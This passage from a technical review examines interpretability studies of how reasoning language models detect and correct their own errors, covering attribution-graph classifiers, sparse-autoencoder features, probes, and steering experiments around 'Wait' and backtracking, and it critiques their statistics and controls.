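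A second expression, `(-(5+(4*9)))`, needed more multiplication rather than less. The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41. No single direction of intervention would therefore have repaired both expressions.

This kind of mistake is hard to find by reading feature labels, because the "multiplication" feature would be active in both the faulty step and a correct one. To tell them apart, a detector would have to combine that feature with information about which brackets haven't been evaluated yet. The researchers note that their classifier doesn't do this, and suggest that future versions could check whether each feature's meaning fits its context.

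The repair may also be superficial. Because the feature is in the last layer, clamping it may only have made "Multiply" less likely as the next word, leaving "Add" as the most likely alternative. The model would then have followed the instruction it had just written. The corrected solution still contains a multiplication, so either the researchers had lifted the clamp by then or the model can multiply without this feature.

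The published evidence consists of these two cases, and the researchers call the first a proof of concept. They don't report how many cases they tried, how often clamping a random active feature would also have worked, or how often the same intervention would break a correct step. The cases show that a multiplication feature can influence which operation the model chooses, but not that the graph statistics used by the classifier, such as density, cause mistakes.

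### The same method on generated code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to programs. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions to MBPP exercises in Python and to versions translated into Java and C++. The researchers used existing transcoders to build one attribution graph per line, then trained a gradient boosting classifier on much the same statistics. GPT-4o labeled each line as right or wrong.

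The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. The best baselines reached 0.514, 0.575 and 0.591, but all were untrained scores, such as the entropy of the next token. A fair comparison would include at least one classifier also trained on the labels, such as a linear probe.

Errors were much more common than in the CRV data. GPT-4o marked 18.4% of the Python lines, 38.3% of the Java lines and 33.2% of the C++ lines as wrong. A Python threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong lines gives about 3.6 false alarms for each wrong line caught, compared with 4.4 if lines were flagged at random.

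The labelling rule could let a classifier score well by estimating how far into the program a line is. Once a line violated the task, GPT-4o had to mark every later line as wrong too. If line 4 of a ten-line function contains the first violation, lines 5 to 10 are also labelled wrong, even if they are harmless. Late lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, and their graphs may also look different because they follow more text. CRV avoids this problem by discarding everything after the first mistake.

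He and colleagues report that the AUROC for Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. They suggest that longer programs provide richer internal activity. The labelling rule could produce the same trend, because position varies more in a long program. Testing a classifier that uses only the line number would show how much of the result depends on position.

The signal transfers weakly between programming languages, although the researchers also describe it as robust across them. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.532 and 0.622. These scores beat the output-probability baseline the researchers chose for comparison, but on C++ the better of the two transferred classifiers only matched the best untrained baseline (0.593 against 0.591).

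As in the CRV study, the evidence for causation is a single detailed example. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, `low` and `high`. The loop continues while `low <= high`, so the model's line `high = mid` can make it run forever. He et al. zeroed a middle-layer feature that they interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic, and the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. They also mention successes from amplifying features but give no success rate.

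The wrong line, `high = mid`, is again correct in other programs, such as another common version of binary search that continues only while `low < high`. A feature that promotes this line could simply be helping the model recall that version. The line would be a problem only when combined with a loop condition from a different version.

### Encoding a whole step at once

CRV and CodeCircuit summarise features at single tokens, although a mistake may depend on the whole step. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a dictionary to represent each step as one sparse list of features. A small language model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and converts its final activation into the list. A second model has to write out the current step from the earlier text and the list.

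The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on feature activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid C,\hat{\mathbf{h}},t_{<i}) + \lambda\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_1$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_L$ are the tokens of the step, $C$ is the earlier text and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the list of features. Because the second model has access to $C$, the features only need to encode what the step adds. For example, if the step reuses a number from an earlier line, the list can indicate which number to copy without storing it again.

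The researchers built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, then trained a small neural network to predict from the features whether a step was correct. For comparison, they used an ordinary SAE, with another network to combine its features over all the tokens of the step.

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the commoner label | 70.5% | 70.7% |
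| Ordinary SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% |

The step-level features did better on GSM8K, but the ordinary SAE did slightly better on MATH-500, which has harder problems. On GSM8K, accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than it would be from always predicting the more common label. These accuracies don't measure how many wrong steps the classifier caught, and it wasn't compared with a classifier that reads the text directly.

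Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are at least partly aware of whether a step is correct before they write it. Their experiment can't show this, because the encoder reads the finished step. The encoder was also trained separately, so its features describe what it extracts from the text, not what the original model represented while writing. The classifier uses the whole list at once, and the study doesn't identify any particular feature as a sign of mistakes. On average, 16% to 29% of the features are active, compared with about 0.1% at each token in CRV's transcoders.

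The features are of some practical use as a verifier. The researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem and weighted each solution's vote by its predicted chance of being correct. Suppose three solutions give 16, with predicted chances of 0.3 each, and two give 13, with 0.9 each. The answer 16 wins a plain vote, but 13 wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 0.9. For the two small models, weighting raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points across three sets of word problems.

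The method helped larger models much less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved one more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, which raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 90%. Qwen2.5-7B solved three more of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Accuracy didn't change for the other four combinations of model and test.

### Finding the step where a long solution fails

Reasoning models often write long solutions in which they try an approach, abandon it and start again, so a wrong step may do no harm if the model corrects it later. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the step after which the model could no longer recover. They took failed solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampled new continuations from many points in each. They counted a solution as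 unrecoverable from a given point if the success rate was 10% or less at that point and at every later point they tested.

This separates problems that were beyond the model from the start, solutions that one step made unrecoverable, and solutions that the model could still have saved at the end. In one example, a model finds a valid approach, makes a sign error and then builds on the wrong result. The goal is to find the step with the sign error.

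The study includes the text-only comparisons missing from the work on CRV and CodeCircuit. A probe on the models' activations predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven properties of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The text alone was therefore enough to predict correctness almost as well as the probe did.

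In a different task, a classifier used one failed solution per problem to decide whether the problem was beyond the model or a single step had ruined the attempt. With transcoder activations from six layers, it beat the best baseline without internal activations by 0.055 in AUROC for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller one. Subhnil and colleagues had set 0.05 in advance as the smallest gain they would count, so only the larger model's result qualified. The classifier did worse on raw activations. The researchers suspect that part of the transcoder's advantage comes from its much larger number of dimensions, but they didn't test a random expansion of the same size.

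None of the individual probes located the decisive step better than a rule based only on the length of the solution. The rule predicts a late step, which works fairly well because recovery usually becomes impossible late in a failed solution. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did worse than the rule in all ten runs, although an average of five such probes did better than the rule under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs. These tests used raw activations, so it is still unknown whether transcoder features would locate the step better.

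## What happens inside a model between a mistake and the word "Wait"

A reasoning model that has just written "5 + 8 = 16" may then write "Wait, 5 + 8 is 13" and continue from the right number. For this to happen, its activations must differ from those for a correct line, and the difference must make "Wait" more likely where a new sentence can start. Most of the evidence about this process comes from difference-in-means directions, but two of the studies below use dictionary features.

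### How closely the word follows a mistake

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often "wait" follows an error. The researchers took the first steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. Each model then continued both versions, and the researchers checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. One of the models was OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have released versions from every stage of its training. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the texts with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

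The word "wait" is therefore evidence of a mistake, but it is unreliable. With an underlying error rate of 50%, about 74% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, but with a rate of 5%, only 13% would.

Many of the remaining "waits" start a routine check. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides them by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the model's final answer. Those before the jump tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while those after it tend to introduce phrases like "let me double-check", which can appear even when there is no mistake.

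Models mostly learn to write "wait" from their training data. Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that didn't use the word. It stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a mathematics benchmark but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. An experiment that counts the word therefore measures a habit that some capable models don't have.

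### A direction that rises at the wrong number

In a weekend experiment in 2025, one researcher looked for the internal signal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from texts written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This model was a sensible choice, because when *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered reasoning steps in three models, it corrected them more often than the Gemma and Llama models did and carried fewer of the errors into its answer.

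The researcher built pairs of texts in three steps:

1. The model solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the researcher cut each solution at a full stop or line break about halfway through.
2. In a copy of each text, the researcher changed the last number before the cut.
3. At the cut, the researcher compared the logits of words that often open a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually".

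This gave about 49,000 pairs. The researcher kept the roughly 21,000 in which the changed number raised the logits by more than 3 on average. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 3 multiplies a word's odds by about 20, so a probability of 1% becomes about 17%.

To find where the difference arises, the researcher patched activations from the changed text into the original, one layer at a time. The effect built up over many layers, but patching at layer 20 of 28 reproduced most of it. The researcher then computed the difference-in-means direction between the changed and original texts at that layer. Patching only the component along this direction still reproduced most of the rise in the logits.

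The next test was to clamp the direction while the model wrote. Clamping it to its typical value for texts with a changed number made the model interrupt correct reasoning to correct itself. The model continued past real errors when the direction was clamped to the lower value typical of the original texts. Clamping also worked outside mathematics, where at the lower value the model did not correct a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo.

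These values are more natural than the negative clamp on the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the model produces them on its own at the ends of sentences. But holding the direction high at every token is still unnatural, and at high settings the model sometimes interrupted itself mid-sentence.

Two results suggest that the direction influences the decision to correct an error, not only the choice of word. The direction partly overlaps with the unembedding of "Wait" and "But", so the clamp might only be changing the probability of "Wait" directly. To check this, the researcher separated the clamp's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers, and found that the effect through later layers was larger. Also, when the low clamp removed "Wait", the model left the error uncorrected instead of opening the correction with another word.

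In one example, traced token by token, activation along the direction was already higher at the changed number than at the same place in the original text. The model therefore has the signal before it could start a correction. The gap shrank as the text went on. The researcher suggests that later MLP layers suppress the correction until the sentence ends, but the evidence is preliminary.

### What the filter leaves out

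The filter makes these results harder to interpret. It keeps only pairs where the changed number already made a correction more likely, so the direction is the average difference between texts that prompt a correction and texts that don't. We expect such a direction to influence corrections whether or not it represents errors.

The 28,000 discarded pairs would be more informative. In some, the change probably created no error, since changing the 3 in "let's try x = 3" makes nothing false. In others, the model presumably missed a real error. If the direction also rose on the missed errors, it would be a good candidate for an error signal that the model can fail to act on. If it stayed low, it would be closer to a signal for starting a correction. The researcher tried a few other thresholds and got much the same direction, but every threshold selects for pairs that prompt a correction.

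Some evidence comes from solutions that the researcher had not altered. Many of the places where the direction's value was highest followed the expected pattern of a mistake, a line break and then "Wait". But the highest value was at a clear error that the model never corrected. So the value can rise without a correction following, as an error signal should.

These few cases from the top of a ranking suggest that very high values often mark errors. They don't show how many errors have low values, or how often the direction has moderately high values on correct text. The researcher says precision and recall still need measuring.

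As with other planted errors, the direction might be responding to an improbable number rather than to the mistake. Replacing a number with an unlikely but correct equivalent, such as 26/2 in place of 13, could test this. If the direction tracks errors, its activation should stay low.

### A similar direction in final answers

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a related direction in larger models from the same family and in Qwen3-4B. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the model's reasoning. On school-level word problems, the R1 models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78%, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right.

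The researchers computed a "critique vector" from the difference between the model's mean activations at the final answers in these silent recoveries and in runs where both the reasoning and the answer were right. In the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the tokens it promotes most include "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually". In Qwen3-4B they include "wrongly" and "Nope". Adding the vector made the models better at finding errors in written solutions, and subtracting it made them worse.

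The vector may represent contradiction in general rather than error specifically. In every silent recovery, the final answer contradicts the reasoning just above it, while in the comparison runs the two agree. A vector for contradiction would fit this pattern, and it would promote words like "but" and "however". Phan and colleagues confirmed that the activations also differ between silent recoveries and runs in which the planted error led to a wrong answer, which shows that the vector isn't just a trace of corrupted text. But only the recoveries contain a contradiction, so this check doesn't show whether the vector represents error or contradiction.

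### Features that are active just before "Wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 32,768 features to look for those that make "wait" more or less likely. The dictionary is a crosscoder trained on layer 15 of both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model.

Let $M(x)$ be the total probability of all spellings of "wait" after a text $x$. The contribution of feature $j$ is the drop in this probability when the feature is set to zero:

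$$m_j(x)=M(x)-M(x\mid f_j=0)$$

Computing this exactly would take one run of the model per feature per text. The researchers estimated it from the gradient:

$$\hat m_j(x)=f_j(x)\;\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}M(x)$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activity, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is its decoder direction in the reasoning model, and the gradient measures how $M$ responds to small changes in the residual stream $\mathbf{a}$. If a feature has an activity of 2, and each unit along its direction adds 0.03 to the probability of "wait", its estimated contribution is 0.06. The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly with the feature's activity, so it can be wrong for features with large effects.

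The researchers averaged the scores over 620 solutions, each cut just before its first "wait". They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most, and examined the texts on which each was most active. The promoting features were mostly active on words like "wait" and "But". Many of the suppressing features were active where reasoning ends or starts over. One was active on the full stop that ends a chain of reasoning, and another on the final answer to a mathematics problem.

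The researchers then steered with each feature at ten strengths, five of them negative. Raising a promoting feature often produced "WaitWait" and little else, and lowering it removed the word. On average, though, raising these features made the first "wait" come slightly later, which the researchers attributed to steering too hard. Raising the suppressing features delayed it much more.

All of these continuations came from one problem, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Some of the steered texts changed by more than one word. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its original approach, repeated that it didn't know, or brought up something irrelevant that it claimed to remember. Raising another feature made the model wrap up and answer, while lowering it made the model look for further solutions. This last case suggests that one reason a feature might suppress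 "wait" is that it makes the model finish, which leaves nothing to reconsider.

These findings don't depend on the model making a mistake. In the prime number problem, the model had already correctly found 2, 19 and 79, and its unsteered "Wait" introduced a check for other combinations. The ranking doesn't use correctness either, because every text in it ends just before a "wait", whatever the reason for it. The features may start a check or a change of approach, and some may also respond to errors. To test this, researchers could use the paired texts from the R1 experiment to compute each feature's contribution with and without the changed number, and look for features whose contribution rises with the change.

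### A signal that the base model already has

Because the crosscoder covers both models, it can also indicate which features the reasoning model gained in training. None of the 50 promoting features were specific to the base model, and more suppressing features than promoting features were specific to the reasoning model. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is imperfect.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result about what training adds. It studies the same pair of models using difference-in-means directions. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked, meaning that it dropped one line of thought for another. The researchers compared the activations shortly before these sentences with the average over all the texts.

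The direction worked best when it came from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. That is usually the start of the previous sentence, so the model's activations already contain something relevant before it writes "Wait".

The researchers also computed a direction from the base model's activations on the same texts. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Apparently, the base model's activations already contain the information, and training on reasoning texts teaches the model to backtrack in response to it.

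The direction from layer 10 barely raised the logits of "wait" and "but" when multiplied by the unembedding, so it doesn't cause backtracking simply by promoting those words. Directions from later layers raised these logits but were worse at causing backtracking. Directions built in the same way from other kinds of sentence, such as those that set up the problem, also had much less effect. However, random noise made "Wait" noticeably more common while the outputs stayed coherent, so some of the model's readiness to backtrack may be a general reaction to disturbance.

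It is unclear what the direction represents. The researchers marked backtracking, not mistakes, so it could represent doubt, difficulty or the end of a line of thought. It is also a poor detector of backtracking, because it is present to some degree across most of the text and is sometimes high without backtracking or low just before backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals the model adds together.

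They measured backtracking mainly by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". When they read the sentences this measure picked out, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. The measure is less accurate under steering. GPT-4o counted 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest strength they checked, so some of the extra "waits" probably weren't backtracking.

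### When the right moment to go back is known

Testing whether such signals help a model requires knowing when it should backtrack. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) used the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters to search for a solution and write "BACK" whenever it returned to an earlier position. A program can check whether the target is still reachable from each position, so they knew exactly when the model had to go back.

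Probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the search. Steering along the probes' directions helped little. The researchers also tried difference-in-means directions and directions optimised to make correct answers more likely. In a comparison of sets of attention heads, the best result was 5 corrected answers out of 256 problems, while 3 or 4 other answers went from right to wrong. The interventions changed how often the model wrote "BACK", but they were not reliably useful.

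The model is tiny and may not search the way a large language model does. But *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports the same gap in ordinary models. A probe predicted wrong solutions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but all four attempts to use the signal for repairs failed. The direction that best separates right from wrong solutions need not be one the model uses to decide whether to go back.

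### Restarts in a model that is pushed off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a different kind of mistake, caused by steering. They asked models everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet, and steered them towards an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

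The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 responses. Directions taken from Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts at about the same rate as the SAE features, so the effect doesn't depend on steering with a dictionary.

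Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, and nobody trained it specifically to correct itself, so its restarts are a useful comparison with those of the R1 models, which learned from texts full of "Wait".

To find features involved in the restarts, the researchers took the model's normal answers to 38 questions and paired each question with the answer to a different one. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the original and shuffled pairs. Ablating all 26 while steering the model cut restarts from 7.4% of responses to 5.5%, or from about 360 to 270. Ablating random features with similar activity gave a rate of 7.9%. The model's first attempts were about as good as before, so the ablation seems to affect whether the model restarts and not how far it strays.

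Three quarters of the restarts survived, so most of the mechanism either lies elsewhere or works without these features. Of the 26 features, eighteen were more active on the shuffled pairs, as a detector of off-topic text should be, and eight were less active. Their automatic labels range from hesitation markers to the acknowledgements sections of academic papers. Two labels suggest noticing a mistake, one about realising mistakes and one about the assistant needing to correct something, but neither feature was more active on the shuffled pairs.

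The researchers repeated the ablation on 20 new questions, with about 240 responses per condition. Restarts fell from 9.6% to 5.9% of responses (roughly 23 to 14), and successful restarts fell from about 12 to 9. The study's text gives a 30–45% reduction in successful restarts, but that range fits only the ablations of the two subgroups (18 features and eight). Ablating all 26 reduced successful restarts by 24%. With so few cases, the differences between these figures mean little. It is still odd that removing the eight features that were less active on off-topic text cut restarts about as much as removing the other 18, which the researchers say they did not expect.

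The timing of the activity looks more like a process that leads from error to correction. In 146 successful restarts, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary answers, and their activity fell once the correction began. A separate set of features has labels that mention mistakes, apologies or self-correction. Their activity stayed low during the off-topic part, rose as the restart approached, and peaked shortly after it began. This is what we'd expect if one group detected the problem and the other helped to produce the correction.

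However, the ordinary answers were on topic from the start, so the higher activity may only reflect off-topic text. To show that the 26 features help trigger a restart, the researchers would need to compare off-topic responses that ended in a restart with those that didn't.

### The text alone can prompt the restart

When a steered model writes that it has made a mistake, it might be detecting the interference with its activations or detecting that its earlier text doesn't answer the question. McKenzie and colleagues separated these possibilities with a prefilling control. They placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses at the start of new responses and let the model continue without steering.

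| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 off-topic characters | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Steering throughout, main experiment | 7.4% | 51% |

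The first four conditions had no interference for the model to detect, so the off-topic text must have been enough to prompt the restart. The model also did much better after restarting, which makes sense because nothing was pushing it off topic again.

It is less certain that the unsteered model restarts more often. The researchers needed long off-topic passages, so they chose questions on which the steered model had not restarted early, which lowers the rate in the fifth row. The passages came from responses in which the steered model eventually restarted, so they may be unusually likely to prompt a restart. The unsteered rates are about the same as the 7.4% in the main experiment, or somewhat higher.

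The control is consistent with the model having an internal error signal. To notice that a text about body positions doesn't answer a question about probability, the model has to represent the mismatch somewhere, and the 26 features may be part of that representation. But the control result can be explained without assuming that the model has a special ability to monitor its own activations. The same is true of the R1 experiment, where the researcher typed the wrong number into the text and the activation along the direction rose when the model read it.

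Reading the text doesn't reliably trigger a restart, since the unsteered model continued without one in at least 86% of cases. When the researchers told the steered model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and about half of them still improved the answer. The instruction may have made the model better at noticing the problem, or just more likely to write the words of a restart.

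Training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of restarts had a similar effect. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not increase.

The researchers also tested whether a steered model stays on topic after restarting because a few sentences about the right subject are enough to keep it there. For 447 successful restarts, they gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length, written without steering, and scored the continuation. These continuations averaged 30.4, compared with 8.7 with no passage and 54.5 for the text that followed the real restarts. The on-topic passage therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

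McKenzie and colleagues consider several explanations for the rest, including that the wording of the correction is especially helpful or that restarting engages other mechanisms in the model. Some of it may come from how they chose the cases, because they used only restarts that had improved the answer but kept the continuations of on-topic passages whether or not they went well. Including the failed restarts would lower the 54.5 and make the comparison fairer.

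## Whether steering reflection features improves correction or only adds checking

Several studies amplify features linked to doubt, reflection or backtracking and report that the model reasons better. Such steering can make the model check its work more often, fix more of its errors, change more right answers to wrong ones, and use more tokens. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these effects. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and steering makes it re-check every answer, using 25% more tokens. If this fixes five wrong answers and spoils four right ones, accuracy rises by one point, the same as if it had fixed one and spoiled none.

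### Choosing features by the words around them

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. To find the features involved in reasoning, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words that are much more common in the reasoning and that suggest doubt, reflection or a change of approach, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Then they gave each feature $i$ a ReasonScore:

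$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{in}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{in}}\,H_i^{\alpha}-\frac{\mu_i^{out}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{out}}$$

$\mu_i^{in}$ is the feature's average activity near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{out}$ is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\alpha$ is 0.7. For example, suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. Its score is 0.003 if it responds equally to all ten words, but −0.001 if it responds to only one.

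The researchers read the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 features that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Neither the scoring nor the selection depends on whether the reasoning was right. A feature that accompanies routine double-checking can score as high as one that responds to a mistake, so this method can find candidate correction features but can't identify features that detect errors.

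They then steered with each feature by adding its decoder direction at twice its maximum activity. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, only nine of the 46 features that accompany words of reflection raised accuracy by at least half a point. Another 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4.

### Four more problems out of thirty

Galichin and colleagues tested the nine best features, and feature 3942, which shortened the model's reasoning, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model answered each question four times, and its most frequent answer counted. The published table includes seven of the ten features. The table below gives the accuracy on each benchmark and, in the last column, the average number of tokens for each, in thousands and in the same order.

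| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 / 3.9 / 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 / 3.4 / 6.7 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 / 4.1 / 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 / 4.1 / 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 / 4.7 / 9.0 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 / 4.2 / 8.1 |
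| 46691 (reflection) | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 / 4.2 / 8.0 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 / 3.6 / 7.5 |

The largest gain is on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Steering feature 61104 raised the number solved from 16 to 20. If steering didn't help and four answers changed at random, all four would change from wrong to right about one time in sixteen. Feature 61104 was also the best of ten features, so luck could easily explain the gain. Steering either of the two features that the researchers present as examples of reflection raised the number solved by one.

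All seven features beat the unsteered model on AIME, but sharing one baseline weakens this evidence. If the unsteered model had an unlucky run, every feature would appear to help, including feature 3942, which shortens the reasoning. The gains on MATH-500 are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers had chosen nine of the features for doing well on that benchmark. The researchers didn't use GPQA to choose features, so it is the fairest test of the three. Six of the seven features gained between 1 and 4 points on GPQA, or two to eight questions.

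The study's abstract reports that amplifying these features raises performance by 2.2% and lengthens reasoning by 20.5%, but the two figures come from different features, both tested on MATH-500. Amplifying feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points with 5% more tokens, while amplifying feature 16778 raised it by 0.8 points with 20.5% more tokens. The largest improvement on AIME came from amplifying feature 61104, which used slightly fewer tokens than the unsteered model on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning did not cause that gain, if it is real.

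The preprint's results were more mixed. Paper Reviews by AI's *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), a machine-written summary, reproduces the preprint's table, which includes four features missing from the published one. Feature 15136 raised AIME from 46.6% to 60.0%, again four problems. But it lowered MATH-500 from 91.0% to 89.6% and GPQA from 54.0% to 50.5%, about seven questions on each. Over the three benchmarks, the model got about ten fewer questions right while writing 13% to 16% more tokens.

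Comparing the preprint with the published version also gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary. The unsteered model scored 54.0% on GPQA in the preprint, with one answer per question, but 50.0% in the published version, even though that score used a vote over four answers. This 4-point difference is as large as the biggest gain from steering on GPQA in the published table.

Neither table shows how many correct answers steering made wrong. A net gain of four AIME problems could mean that steering fixed four and spoiled none, or that it fixed seven and spoiled three.

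### Adding "wait" to ordinary text

If these features activate because of words typical of reflection, amplifying them may add those words without adding useful reflection. The word-insertion test by Ma and colleagues is directly relevant because it included the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained.

They selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and general web text. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, then inserted two or three of them into 64-token web passages. They tried several methods, including placing the words at the start, scattering them, and inserting them with the words that usually come before them. With one set of reasoning texts, 77 of the 100 features became more active, and with another set, 59 did. Activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations in only 46 and 25 features,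 respectively.

Some features passed this test, so Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for up to 20 of them in each setting. The model generated a hypothesis about what each feature responded to, then wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, keeping the meaning the same. They counted a false alarm if the feature reached half its maximum activity on text without reasoning, and a miss if it stayed below 5% on reworded reasoning. All 248 features tested this way failed, including 40 from the R1 dictionary. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan or a problem, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

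The rewritten texts are the stronger evidence, because they show that a text can contain the same reasoning while the feature barely activates. But the procedure is a strict test, since a language model given ten rounds of attempts might also find counterexamples for features whose meaning nobody disputes. Running the procedure on some of those features would show how often it rejects a good one.

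Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of their candidates, again at twice the maximum activity. On AIME, the unsteered model solved eight problems, and the steered versions solved six, three and eight. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of the features therefore pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Ma and colleagues describe the results as minimal changes or declines. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The steering was too strong for the model, so we can't conclude much about reflection from these results.

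### What defenders can reply

Ma and colleagues ranked features by how well they separate reasoning text from web text, while Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore and then read the examples. The two lists may overlap, but a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature could mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which would pass the test alone.

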